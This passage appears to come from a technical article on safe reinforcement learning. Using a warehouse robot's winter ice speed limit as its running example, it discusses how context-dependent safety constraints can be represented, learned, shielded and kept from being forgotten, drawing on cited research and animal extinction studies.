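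Contexts also differ in how well the agent can observe them. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test environments with adjustable conditions, gives three examples. An agent may know its context exactly (a broken leg), measure it with noise (the friction of a floor) or be unable to observe it at all (the mass of an external object).

### Rules and layout

*Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) splits the context into two parts. The *behavioural* context is the rules by which the environment responds to the agent, such as how far it slides after braking. The *physical* context is the setting where those rules apply, including the location, walls and obstacles. In a warehouse, ice changes the rules, while moving a rack changes only the layout. If the rules stay the same, the agent should be able to reuse what it has learned. If some of them change, it should adapt,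 and if it meets new rules, it has to learn them without losing the old ones.

Mesbah and Wu tested the easiest of these cases, in which only the layout and location change. They trained two kinds of *world model* (a learned model that predicts the result of an action) in one room of a grid world. After 100,000 steps they froze the models and measured their prediction errors in three other rooms, where moving and turning worked exactly as before. Models that received the agent's coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms. Models that received the distances to nearby obstacles were much more stable, and models with both inputs fell in between. Models with coordinates made larger errors even when the researchers only moved the original room 26 or 39 cells sideways.

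Mesbah and Wu describe the distance input as an optimistic reference because its design makes it less sensitive to such moves. They also measured prediction errors, not harm. Still, the result suggests that if the warehouse opens a second bay, the robot's limit is more likely to carry over if it is stored with friction and the distance to the nearest rack. A limit stored with map coordinates won't apply there, and a cost model that takes coordinates as input may make poor predictions.

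### Is the context just part of the state?

A sceptic could object that none of this needs a separate concept. If ice matters, the designer can add it to the state along with position, speed and load. With $z$ for the context, the enlarged state is $(s,z)$, and the cost becomes

$$\tilde c\big((s,z),a\big)=c(s,a,z).$$

Mathematically, this is an ordinary cost function on an ordinary state. Keeping the context separate adds little if the robot always knows whether the floor is icy and sees both conditions every day. It is useful when the context is hidden, changes slowly or rarely comes back.

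If the robot can't see the ice, adding $z$ to the state only makes part of the state hidden, and the robot must estimate it. Knowing that $z$ stays fixed for a while helps. Suppose one braking test identifies the floor correctly 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, three independent tests that all indicate ice give odds of 4³, or 64 to 1, that the floor is icy, a probability of about 98%. This calculation holds only if the floor was the same during all three tests. The robot's position, by contrast, changes at every step, so old readings of it quickly lose their value.

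Conditions that change slowly can be missing from recent training data. A robot moves at many speeds in a single trip, so any batch of recent data covers most of them. But months of data may contain no ice, and a model trained on that data risks catastrophic forgetting of what it learned about ice. A designer who treats ice as a context knows which old data to save and which predictions to test before winter.

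A cap on average cost does especially little to limit cost in rare contexts. If one crossing in ten is on ice, a robot that drives fast on every icy day, at a cost of 3 per icy crossing and 0 otherwise, has an average cost of only 0.3, well within a budget of 1. A separate budget for icy crossings prevents this. The enlarged state also allows separate budgets, but the designer must first decide which values of $z$ need one, which amounts to defining contexts.

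Telling the agent its context can also help it learn. Benjamins and colleagues report that agents given the context solved tasks sooner and coped better with new conditions than agents that had to infer it. Their evidence mostly concerns dynamics. Of the 131 adjustable features in their collection, 98% affect how the environment moves and only 5% affect the reward. The collection had no contexts designed for safety.

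### When the same observation calls for different behaviour

When two tasks present the same observation but require different actions, no single policy can do both well. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) call this problem *interference* in *Same State, Different Task* and distinguish it from forgetting. Better memory won't solve it if the agent can't tell its contexts apart.

In one experiment, an agent had to hold a pendulum at +90° in one task and at −90° in the other. It trained on each task three times, switching every 20,000 steps, and stored all its experience in one shared memory. Nothing in its input showed which task it was doing. The agent learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, a compromise that was wrong for both tasks.

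The robot could make the same mistake. Mixing saved winter data with spring data protects against forgetting only if the input shows which data came from ice. Suppose half the examples recommend 0.5 m/s and half recommend 2 m/s, for floors that look the same to the robot. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 1.25 m/s. At that speed the robot needs about 80 centimetres to stop on ice, compared with 13 centimetres at the old limit of 0.5 m/s, and it is still slower than necessary on dry concrete.

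Kessler and colleagues avoided the compromise by giving each task its own output layer, or *head*, on top of a shared network. They also used EWC, the method that protects important weights, to limit forgetting in the shared part. On five maze tasks whose opening views can look alike, the results were as follows:

| Agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| One policy with a shared memory | 0.01 |
| Separate heads, agent told the task | 0.85 |
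| Separate heads, agent infers the task | 0.59 |
| Separate heads, agent told the task, no EWC | 0.45 |
| Separate heads and a separate memory for each task | 0.99 |

Separate heads removed most of the interference, but the agent still needed protection against forgetting. Having to infer the task lowered the success rate from 0.85 to 0.59. On a second set of five tasks, which included mazes with locked doors, the agent did about as well when it inferred the task (0.63) as when it was told (0.60).

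### How finely to divide the contexts

Interference can show when to split a context. If two situations look the same under the current description but need different limits, the description is too coarse. Suppose one day in five is icy in a context called "cold season". If a fast crossing skids half the time on ice and never on a dry floor, the skid rate for the whole context is 10%. An operator who tolerates up to 15% would approve fast driving all season, including on the icy days, while one who tolerates only 5% would forbid it even on the four days in five when it is safe.

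Contexts defined too finely have too little data. Suppose the operator distinguishes four thicknesses of ice, three loads, three degrees of tyre wear and two bays, which makes 72 contexts. Showing that the skid rate at a given speed is below 5% takes 60 crossings without a skid, by the rule of thumb used earlier. Testing every context separately would take 4,320 crossings on ice, or 43 icy days at 100 crossings a day.

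Narrowly defined contexts are also hard to tell apart. From 0.5 m/s, the robot stops in about 12.7 centimetres on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.10, and in about 10.6 centimetres with a coefficient of 0.12. If its measurement can be off by 3 centimetres, a single braking test can't reliably distinguish the two. The same speed limit would suit both, so the operator can merge such contexts and pool their data.

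Splitting a context in two is worthwhile if the right limits differ enough to matter and the robot can tell which one applies. If the limits differ but the robot can't tell which applies, it is usually safer to apply the stricter limit to both. The operator should keep the original records of temperature, load and stopping distance even after merging the contexts, because a new sensor may make a finer division possible later, and without the records the separate limits would be lost.

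### When a surprise calls for a new context

In June, the robot skids on a floor it had classified as dry. Its estimate for dry floors may be slightly wrong, or the floor may have a new hazard, such as spilled oil. The robot may slow down all summer if it records the skid under "dry", but if it creates a new context after every odd reading, it will soon have dozens of contexts with one example each.

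Statisticians have a standard way to express how readily a learner should expect something new, known as the *Chinese restaurant process*. Customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each one joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes an empty table with a probability proportional to a fixed number $\alpha$, the *concentration*. Here the customers are episodes and the tables are contexts. After $t$ episodes, of which $N_k$ belonged to context $k$, the probabilities for the next episode are

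$$P(\text{context }k)=\frac{N_k}{t+\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{new context})=\frac{\alpha}{t+\alpha}.$$

With a concentration of 1 and nine past episodes, the chance that the next episode belongs to a new context is 1 in 10. If six of the past episodes were dry and three were icy, the next has a 6 in 10 chance of being dry and a 3 in 10 chance of being icy. At a concentration of 0, all episodes share one context, and as the concentration grows without limit, every episode gets its own.

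These are only the probabilities before the robot looks at the evidence. It then multiplies each by how well that context predicts what happened, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a skid on a day when the floor thermometer reads 18 °C, with invented but plausible values, this gives:

| Context | Probability beforehand | How well it predicts the event | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
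| Dry | 0.6 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Icy | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.3% |
| New | 0.1 | 0.1 | 94% |

A smaller surprise has the opposite result. Suppose the robot brakes at −5 °C and slides 15 centimetres instead of the expected 13. The likelihood of this distance might be 0.2 under the icy context and 0.001 under the dry one. Under a new context, which has no data and spreads its predictions widely, it might be 0.05. The probability of the icy context is then about 91%, so the robot should keep that context and adjust its estimate of the stopping distance. *Latent-cause* models apply the same principle to memory. A latent cause is a hidden condition that produces what the learner observes. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, a new memory forms when no known cause predicts the current observations well enough.

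The method's result depends on what the robot counts as an episode. If every crossing counts, then after 25,000 dry crossings the prior chance of a new context is only about 1 in 25,000. Days or spells of weather would be more sensible units. The calculation also leaves out harm. An operator can undo an unnecessary split by merging the contexts later, but can undo a bad merge only if the original records survive. When the probabilities are close and an error could injure someone, splitting is the safer choice. The new context should start with a strict limit, because the robot knows almost nothing about it.

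### What extinguished fear shows about splitting

Psychologists have tested a similar idea in animals. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone followed by a shock learns to freeze at the tone. In *extinction*, the experimenter plays the tone without the shock until the freezing declines. In 1979 Bouton and Bolles trained rats in one setting (A) and extinguished their fear in another (B). The fear returned when they tested the rats in A or in an unfamiliar setting (C), but not in B. Psychologists call this return of fear outside the extinction setting *renewal*. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* draws the usual conclusion from such results, that extinction inhibits the expression of fear memories without erasing them.

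*Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) explains renewal with a latent-cause model based on the Chinese restaurant process. With a concentration of 0.1, the simulated animal assigned training and extinction to different causes, and its fear returned in both contexts A and C. With a concentration of 0, the model could not form a second cause, so it averaged all its experience together, much as an agent does when it overwrites a constraint, and renewal disappeared. In one study, rats with one type of damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, also showed impaired renewal, but two earlier studies with other types of damage had found it intact.

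If large surprises create new memories and small ones revise old ones, then removing the shocks gradually should weaken the fear more permanently. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this prediction in rats that had received three pairings of a tone with a shock. The next day, every rat heard 24 tones. The standard group received no shocks. The gradual group received five, at widening intervals (tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15), and the reverse group received five at narrowing intervals (tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15). No group received shocks during the last nine tones. One experiment tested the rats' fear again after 30 days, with 15 or 16 rats per group. Another tested it after two reminder shocks without a tone, with 8 to 12 per group.

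The figures give the share of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing, at the end of extinction and in the later test:

| Group | 30 days later | After reminder shocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 24% → 28% | 13% → 54% |
| Gradual | 30% → 22% | 26% → 32% |
| Reverse | 27% → 34% | 23% → 56% |

The gradual and reverse groups received the same number of shocks during extinction, so that number alone can't explain the difference between them. *Corrigendum* (2021) removed one rat included by mistake, which changed a secondary result but not the main one.

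Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, found the same effect when they weakened the shocks over three days instead of spacing them out. Across six experiments, 46 rats with gradual extinction showed less return of fear than 47 with standard extinction, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Giving the same weaker shocks in scrambled order didn't help, and neither did dropping immediately to the weakest shock. The advantage reversed when extinction took place in a different setting from training or began three weeks later. Place and time therefore seem to affect whether rats form a new memory, as does surprise about the shock.

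The evidence in people is weaker. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tested 31 people and found less return of fear in their startle response, but not in their skin conductance or their own ratings. A larger experiment with 108 people, by Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal of electrodermal conditional responses*, was inconclusive because fear did not fully extinguish in the gradual group. Participants in that group seemed to have worked out the pattern of shocks and to expect the next one. Wang and colleagues also cite three experiments by Quintero and colleagues, with 339 people in total, that found no benefit.

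A therapist wants the fear to stay away, but a robot's caution should return when the ice does. A rat freezing in fear is also a poor model of a cost function with a budget, so these experiments can't show which algorithm a robot should use. They do suggest that a slow thaw may be more likely than a sudden one to make a robot overwrite its winter limit, a hazard worth checking for.

Suppose friction in the bay rises from 0.10 to 0.60 in ten daily steps of 0.05, and the robot opens a new context only when a reading differs from its current estimate by more than 0.10. If it updates the estimate every day, no step is large enough to open a new context. By the end, the context labelled "icy" describes dry concrete, and its speed limit may have risen to match. If the robot instead compares each reading with the friction it first recorded for that context, it opens a new one on the third day, when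 friction reaches 0.25, and the icy context keeps its original speed limit.

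## Learning one cost model that takes the context as an input

Once the operator has defined the contexts, the robot has to predict how much harm its actions would do in each one. It can learn separate cost functions for ice and dry concrete, or a single function, called a *task-conditioned cost model*, that takes the context as an extra input. For the same place and speed, a good task-conditioned model predicts a high cost on ice and none on dry concrete. What the robot learns about racks and walls in summer also improves its predictions for winter. But both seasons share the same network weights, so training on one can make the predictions for the other worse.

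### From recorded trips to a cost model

Each training record holds the state $s$, the robot's action $a$, the cost $c$ that followed, the next state $s'$ and some information about the context. This information can be a label, such as "icy", or the robot's last few dozen transitions. An *encoder*, usually a neural network, turns the context information into a short list of numbers, $z$. To recognise ice from past transitions, the encoder has to pick up signs such as long slides after braking, so the robot must have braked at least once.

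Two networks then use $z$ to predict harm. The *cost predictor* $\hat c(s,a,z)$ estimates the cost of the next step, and the *cost-to-go critic* $Q(s,a,z)$ estimates the total discounted cost from this action onwards. A third network, $f(s,a,z)$, predicts the next state and helps to train the encoder. In a basic version, training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, averaged over the records:

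$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c(s,a,z)-c)^2\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(s,a,z)-c-\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a',z')\big)^2\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(s,a,z)-s'\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy would choose in the next state, $z'$ is the updated context, and $\bar Q$ is a slowly changing copy of the critic that keeps the training target stable. The cost loss moves predictions closer to the observed costs. The critic loss trains the current estimate to match the cost just incurred plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The dynamics loss matters because most trips cause no harm, so the encoder learns little from them through the other two losses, whereas every braking manoeuvre provides information about friction.

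Suppose the only cost is 1 for hitting a rack, and a robot that enters the icy bay at 2 m/s hits one three steps later. The cost predictor correctly gives 0 at the doorway, because the next step is harmless. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic should give $0.99^3$, or about 0.97, on ice and 0 on dry concrete. A shield that has to act before the doorway therefore needs the critic.

The model can learn this difference only from fast crossings in both contexts. A robot that obeys its winter limit no longer crosses ice fast, so the operator has to keep the records of the original skids. After training, the operator can change only the context $z$ while holding the state and speed fixed. If the predicted cost stays the same, the context isn't affecting the prediction.

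### Putting the context into the dynamics or into the cost

*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents an early system of this type, but its context affects only the predicted motion. In one simulation, a robot arm brings medicine to a patient who moves differently in each episode. The encoder summarises the episode so far, a learned model uses this summary to predict where the arm and patient will be, and a planner penalises plans that risk the arm touching the patient. The researchers specified the safe states in advance, and these never change.

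The delivery robot could use the same approach. Given the rule "do not hit a rack" and an accurate model of braking, it could work out a safe speed for each floor. The rule holds all year, so nobody would have a reason to overwrite it in April. But this only works when the context changes the physics. A permission has no effect on braking, so it has to be included in the cost function or the budget.

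### Separating shared constraints from those of one context

Some constraints, such as not hitting racks, hold in every context. A designer can make this explicit by splitting the cost into two parts:

$$c(s,a,z)=c_{\text{shared}}(s,a)+c_{\text{specific}}(s,a,z)$$

The data do not determine how to split a cost into shared and context-specific parts. If fast driving costs 1 on ice and 0 on dry concrete, the shared part could be 0, with 1 added on ice, or it could be 0.5, with 0.5 added on ice and subtracted on dry concrete. A penalty on the square of the specific part would select the second split, which would then put a cost on fast driving in every new context. A better rule is to forbid negative specific costs and make the shared part as large as possible. The shared cost of an action is then its lowest cost in any known context, which is 0 for fast driving and 1 for hitting a rack, since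 that costs 1 on any floor.

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) learned a constraint from expert demonstrations instead of recorded costs. They assumed that all tasks have the same constraint and differ only in their rewards. If an expert passes up an action that would earn more reward, the action is probably forbidden. Their algorithm alternates between training a policy for each task under the current constraint and revising the constraint to penalise what these policies do but the experts do not.

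They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where the robot could walk through walls, at a cost of 1 per step. From demonstrations of a single task, the algorithm learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, because it could not tell forbidden squares from squares the expert had no need to visit. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking their maximum, also failed. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

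Exact recovery is much harder. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible given one suitably different expert policy for each state-action pair, which would be 64 policies for a 4 × 4 grid with four moves. They argue that exact recovery is too strong a goal, and that an agent can often be safe on similar tasks without it.

Assuming that all the experts share one constraint would remove the robot's winter speed limit. The multi-task algorithm can learn only constraints that every expert satisfies. If one summer expert crosses the bay at 2 m/s, the algorithm cannot learn a ban on that speed, however slowly the winter experts drive.

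*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead allows the experts to follow different constraints, as truck and car drivers do when they keep different distances. Its algorithm sorts unlabeled demonstrations into types and learns a function $\phi(s,a\mid z)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ is safe for type $z$. It then trains a policy for each type and repeats these steps. It sorts whole trips because drivers of different types can behave identically at many moments.

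Their main tests used pairs of simulated robots with opposite forbidden zones. Policies trained with this method never broke their constraints in two of the four environments, but broke them in 25% to 55% of runs in the other two. In one of those two, which used a walking robot, policies trained with a single constraint learned for both types broke the constraints in every run. The sorting also recovered from early mistakes, since giving 20% of the demonstrations the wrong type in the first round had little effect on final performance.

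*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this work as departing from the usual assumption that all experts respect the same constraint. Even a single unknown constraint remains hard to learn from demonstrations. The method proposed in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reduced the cost in a simulated driving task by 76% compared with unconstrained training, though the standard deviation was larger than the remaining cost. An older method reduced it by 88%, but its reward fell to −14.12 and it failed the task.

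### Training a policy that reads the context from its history

The simplest way to use a cost model is to train the policy on $r-\lambda_z\,\hat c(s,a,z)$, with a separate penalty weight $\lambda_z$ for each context. The algorithm changes the winter weight only when the floor is icy, so the weight doesn't shrink over the spring as a single shared weight would. But continued training can still change the policy and the network that computes $\hat c$.

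*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by freezing the network's weights before deployment. Its method, SCARED, first trains an agent on many tasks, each with its own rewards and costs. The agent then adapts only through its input, which includes the states, actions, rewards and costs of its previous episodes on the current task. The paper gives the risk of catastrophic forgetting as one reason not to update the weights during deployment.

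The agent should collect as much reward as possible while the expected cost $g_k$ of every episode $k$ stays within the budget $\delta$. For this, SCARED maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[g_k-\delta\big]_+,\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\big[\lambda+\eta\max_k(g_k-\delta)\big]_+$$

where $G(\tau_k)$ is the reward in episode $k$, $\eta$ is a step size, and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the budget is 1 and three episodes have expected costs of 3, 0 and 0. Simply adding up the differences gives $2-1-1=0$, and so no penalty. With the brackets, the total is 2, because cheap episodes can't offset an expensive one. The penalty weight rises whenever the worst episode is over budget.

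Moeini and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any policy these updates converge to satisfies the constraint and earns the most reward possible. They do not prove that training will reach such a policy, or that the agent will be safe on unfamiliar tasks. In practice, one critic estimates future reward and another estimates future cost, and training penalizes the policy for future cost in episodes that exceed the budget.

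The tests of SCARED used five benchmarks: a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, two navigation tasks in which the robot cannot sense goals or hazards from a distance, and HalfCheetah and Ant with a speed limit that varies between tasks. In the grid and navigation tasks, obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. As the history grew, reward rose and cost fell on all five benchmarks, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. Two competing methods that updated their weights during testing did not adapt safely.

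However, the agent often has to run into a danger to learn where it is. In the grid world, it finds an obstacle by stepping on it. A delivery robot of this kind might not recognise the ice until its first skid of December, unless its history already contains a long slide or a low temperature. Its frozen weights would still hold the general link between long slides and the need to drive slowly, but it would have details of last winter only if they were still in the history it receives.

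Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add an explicit correction to a frozen policy. A cost predictor estimates each action's cost, $\hat c$, and the agent multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-\lambda\hat c}$ before choosing. After each episode, $\lambda$ rises if the cost was over budget and falls if it was under. During training, the cost loss updates only the predictor, not the network it shares with the policy.

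This lowered the average cost in all five environments, but it also lowered the final reward in four. The predictor predicts only one step ahead, so it would miss the danger at the icy doorway. The penalty weight also returns to zero at the start of each deployment, so if a new deployment began in December, the robot would lose whatever caution this weight had built up the winter before.

### A shield that compares predicted cost with the remaining budget

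A cost-to-go critic can also check individual actions. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) add such a check to SCARED. An encoder turns the history and current state into a list of numbers $Z_t$, and an *ensemble* of critics, several networks that make the same prediction, estimates the future cost of each candidate action. The shield uses the highest estimate:

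$$b_Q(Z_t,B_t,A)=B_t-\max_i Q_i(Z_t,A)$$

$B_t$ is the budget left in the episode. A positive *barrier* $b_Q$ means the remaining budget covers the predicted cost of action $A$. If the barrier is negative, the shield multiplies the action's weight by $e^{b_Q}$, which makes the action less likely but still possible.

Suppose the robot has 2 units of budget left, and three critics predict costs of 1.5, 2.2 and 3.5 for a fast crossing. The barrier is $2-3.5=-1.5$, which reduces the weight of driving fast to 22% of its original value. If the robot would otherwise drive fast 80% of the time and slowly 20%, and driving slowly is well within budget, it still drives fast 47% of the time. The result also depends on the unit of cost. Multiplying all costs and budgets by ten would make the barrier −15, and the robot would almost never drive fast.

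A hard version removes every action with a negative barrier and, if no actions are left, takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. It performed about as well as the soft version, so the researchers kept the soft version because it is less sensitive to small errors near the threshold.

They also prove how much of the safety margin can disappear in one step. Let $b_V$ be the barrier of the best candidate action in a given state. Then

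$$b_V(Z_{t+1},B_{t+1})\;\ge\; b_Q(Z_t,B_t,A_t)-\Delta_t-L\,\varepsilon$$

The *Bellman error* $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the critics underestimated the sum of the cost just incurred and the predicted cost from the next state. The number $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in predicting that state's encoding, and $L$ is the most the critics' estimate can change per unit of that error.

With a margin of 1, a Bellman error of 0.3, $L=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the next margin is at least 0.5. If the errors stay this large, the bound reaches zero after two steps, even if the robot always chooses the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. On an unfamiliar floor, these errors are unknown in advance. The bound also does not guarantee that the soft shield will keep the robot within budget, because it can still choose an action with a negative barrier.

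The experiments compared SCARED with and without the shield, averaging over 100 test tasks:

| Benchmark | Reward without → with shield | Cost without → with shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid world | 0.62 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.87 |
| Point navigation | Higher early on | 4.00 → 2.99, from episode 3 |
| Car navigation | Higher early on | 2.95 → 2.37, from episode 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.75 → 154.26 | 1.84 → 0.35 |
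| Ant | 247.80 → 324.36 | 1.34 → 0.34 |

In both navigation tasks, the shield raised the cost at first. That would be a serious weakness for a robot on the first icy morning, when it has little history of the new conditions. On HalfCheetah, the shield reduced the reward by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that poor state predictions made it too cautious, since prediction error was largest on that benchmark. When they varied the budget, the shield exceeded it only when the budget was close to zero. Their safety requirement limits the average cost over all test episodes, so it is weaker than SCARED's limit on each episode.

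### Supplying the constraint as a picture

A user can also specify the constraint itself while the robot is running. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that sweeps clutter from a table. On one job it must keep objects out of a certain area, and on another it must collect them there. The user supplies a picture of the outcome to avoid, and an encoder turns it into a list of numbers, $z_c$.

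The system measures how similar the current situation is to that picture. The margin $\ell(z;z_c)$ is the negative of this similarity, so a low value means that failure is close. Training looks for a value function that satisfies

$$V(z;z_c)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z;z_c)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z;z_c),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\,V(z';z_c)\Big\}$$

where $z$ is now the encoded current state and $z'$ the next one. A cost-to-go critic adds up harm over time, but this function tracks the closest approach to failure, assuming that the robot does its best to stay away. If a proposed action leads to a state whose value is at or below a threshold, the system replaces it with the action that best avoids the failure.

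The system prepares for constraints it has not yet received by training inside a learned world model on randomly chosen images from its own data, treating each in turn as the failure. *Conformal prediction* then sets the similarity threshold from pairs of images that show the same failure. With 99 such pairs and a target of catching 90% of failures, it sorts the pairs from most to least similar and uses the similarity of the 90th as the threshold. The guarantee from conformal prediction covers the recognition of similar images, but Agrawal and colleagues also apply the threshold to the value function, assuming that its errors are small.

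In tests with a simulated car and a real robot arm, the system adapted to new pictures without retraining, and it performed about as well on each constraint as a filter trained only for that constraint. An operator could therefore archive the picture of an old constraint, such as a toppled rack, and reinstate the constraint years later, provided the encoder and value function had not changed. But many constraints, such as a limit of 0.5 m/s or a permission that has expired, have no obvious picture.

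### Changing the budget or threshold with the context

Even a perfect cost function can fail if every context has the same budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports a test with a budget of 20 for all of its simulated tasks. On two of the harder tasks, pushing an object and pressing buttons, reward fell to near zero for every method, including one that was given the true costs.

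The cost budget can also be an input. In 2023, *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced policies that adapt to new cost thresholds without retraining. *CDCP* (2026) does this for several tasks at once, using one model to generate trajectories and giving each task its own threshold. Setting the remaining budget to zero turns a limit on total cost into a limit on every step, because nonnegative costs sum to zero only if each one is zero.

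Contexts can also set the thresholds of hand-written rules, without a learned cost network. Tomashevskiy tested this in LILAC+, which uses the adaptive constraints mentioned earlier. A simulated car has to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise change. The system adjusts the required gaps between cars, the minimum time to a collision and how fast the car may approach others, based on current and predicted conditions. It tightens these limits further if conditions seem likely to change faster than the agent can adapt.

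The results below are averages over 30 runs under strong changes in conditions. A violation is a time step in which the car broke a safety rule.

| Constraints | Violations | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. Adaptive constraints removed about two thirds of the rest and lowered the reward by a further 8%. The main comparison did not include a stricter fixed rule, which might have achieved something similar. However, the car with adaptive constraints kept slightly less clearance on average than the car with fixed constraints, so it did not reduce violations simply by staying further away from everything.

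The more important limitation is that the context detector read the current conditions directly from the simulator. The car had to predict how conditions would change, but it almost never had to identify the current ones. The experiment therefore shows what adaptive constraints can do when the context is known, but hardly tests what happens when the agent misidentifies it. For example, a delivery robot with a faulty thermometer could apply its summer limit on ice, and these results don't show how often that would happen.

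### Overwriting, unfamiliar contexts and rare hazards

A context input doesn't protect a network from catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is *replay*, which mixes saved winter records into later training. Drawing batches at random may not be enough, because with 2,000 icy transitions among a million dry ones, a batch of 256 contains an icy one only about 40% of the time. Reserving a quarter of each batch for icy transitions would guarantee 64 of them.

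Another remedy is to freeze the parts of the network that winter predictions depend on, and train only a small addition for new contexts. SCARED and the Q-barrier shield freeze the whole network during deployment. This prevents overwriting, but the robot then can't permanently learn about a hazard it did not meet in training. The experiments on both systems did not include a later round of training, so they don't show whether replay would preserve an old constraint in these systems.

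The model's output for an unfamiliar context is a guess. If a robot was trained on friction values of 0.1 and 0.6, its model will produce a cost estimate for 0.3, but no data confirm it. The estimate may be worse for values outside the training range. Chen and colleagues found that in a pole-balancing task, most violations occurred when the pole's length and the weights of the pole and cart were far from the middle of their ranges.

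An ensemble can make such guesses more cautious. If three critics predict costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 for the same action, their average is 0.47, but a shield that takes the maximum uses 0.9. This helps only if the critics' predictions differ. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and if that data never included oil on the floor, all three may predict that it is harmless. Chen and colleagues added a different safeguard by checking each plan against both the learned model and a fixed model trained beforehand in a simulator. This reduced violations considerably, especially early in training, with little loss of reward.

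A cost model can miss rare hazards even in familiar contexts. If one transition in 1,000 has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, a model that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001. Chen and colleagues therefore gave unsafe records priority when they trained their motion model. Its predictions improved in unsafe states and did not get worse in safe ones.

The same method can bias a cost model. Sampling more records from icy days doesn't distort the predictions as long as the context input identifies those days, but sampling more skids does. If a fast crossing on ice causes a skid 10% of the time and the algorithm draws skids five times as often as other outcomes, the model will learn a rate of about 36%. Giving each skid one fifth of the normal weight in the loss corrects this, and the model still sees more skids.

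An average cost can also hide rare, very high costs. An action that always costs 1 has the same expected cost as an action that costs 100 once in 100 trials and 0 otherwise. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) replaces the single estimate with a critic that predicts the whole distribution of costs, and applies the constraint to the average of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5% of trials, that average is 1 for the first action and 20 for the second.

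## Building a library of separate constraints

The operator can write down the winter speed limit as an entry in a *constraint library* instead of making it part of a neural network. The library stores separate constraints, each with its own condition for use. Training on dry floors can't alter the entry, and anyone can read it. But somebody has to decide what the entry should record and what the robot should do when several entries apply at once.

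### What an entry should record

"Stay below 0.5 m/s in the bay" is enough for a robot in December, but in April nobody could tell from it why the limit exists or when it is safe to lift. A fuller entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the loading bay |
| --- | --- |
| Constraint | In the bay, stay below 0.5 m/s at every step |
| Condition | The floor thermometer reads below 2 °C, or measured friction is below 0.3. A low-speed braking test that shows friction of 0.3 or more lifts the limit for that crossing |
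| Evidence | Logs of the December skids, the slowest at 0.9 m/s, with temperature, load and tyre wear. No skids at or below 0.5 m/s |
| Physical assumptions | Standard tyres, with a friction coefficient of 0.10 on ice |
| Author and date | Site safety engineer, 20 December, version 1 |
| If the condition can't be checked | Treat the floor as icy |
| Review | Every November, and after any change to the tyres, brakes, floor or heating |

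Without the skid logs, a later operator could not tell a real hazard from a faulty sensor, or judge whether 0.8 m/s would be slow enough. The date shows which floor and tyres the evidence applies to.

The instruction for a failed check guards against a programming mistake that is easy to make. Many programs store a failed sensor reading as "not a number", and in standard computer arithmetic every less-than comparison with that value is false. A program that tests only whether the temperature is below 2 °C would therefore lift the limit whenever the thermometer broke. The test needs three results (true, false and unknown), and the robot should enforce this limit unless the result is false.

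### Combining entries that conflict

Before each action, the robot checks the condition of every entry and collects those that apply. Each has a *violation function* $g_i(s,a)$, which is positive if action $a$ in state $s$ breaks the constraint, and zero or negative otherwise. For the ice limit, with $v$ for speed, it is $v-0.5$. To enforce all the collected entries, the robot requires

$$\max_i\, g_i(s,a)\le 0.$$

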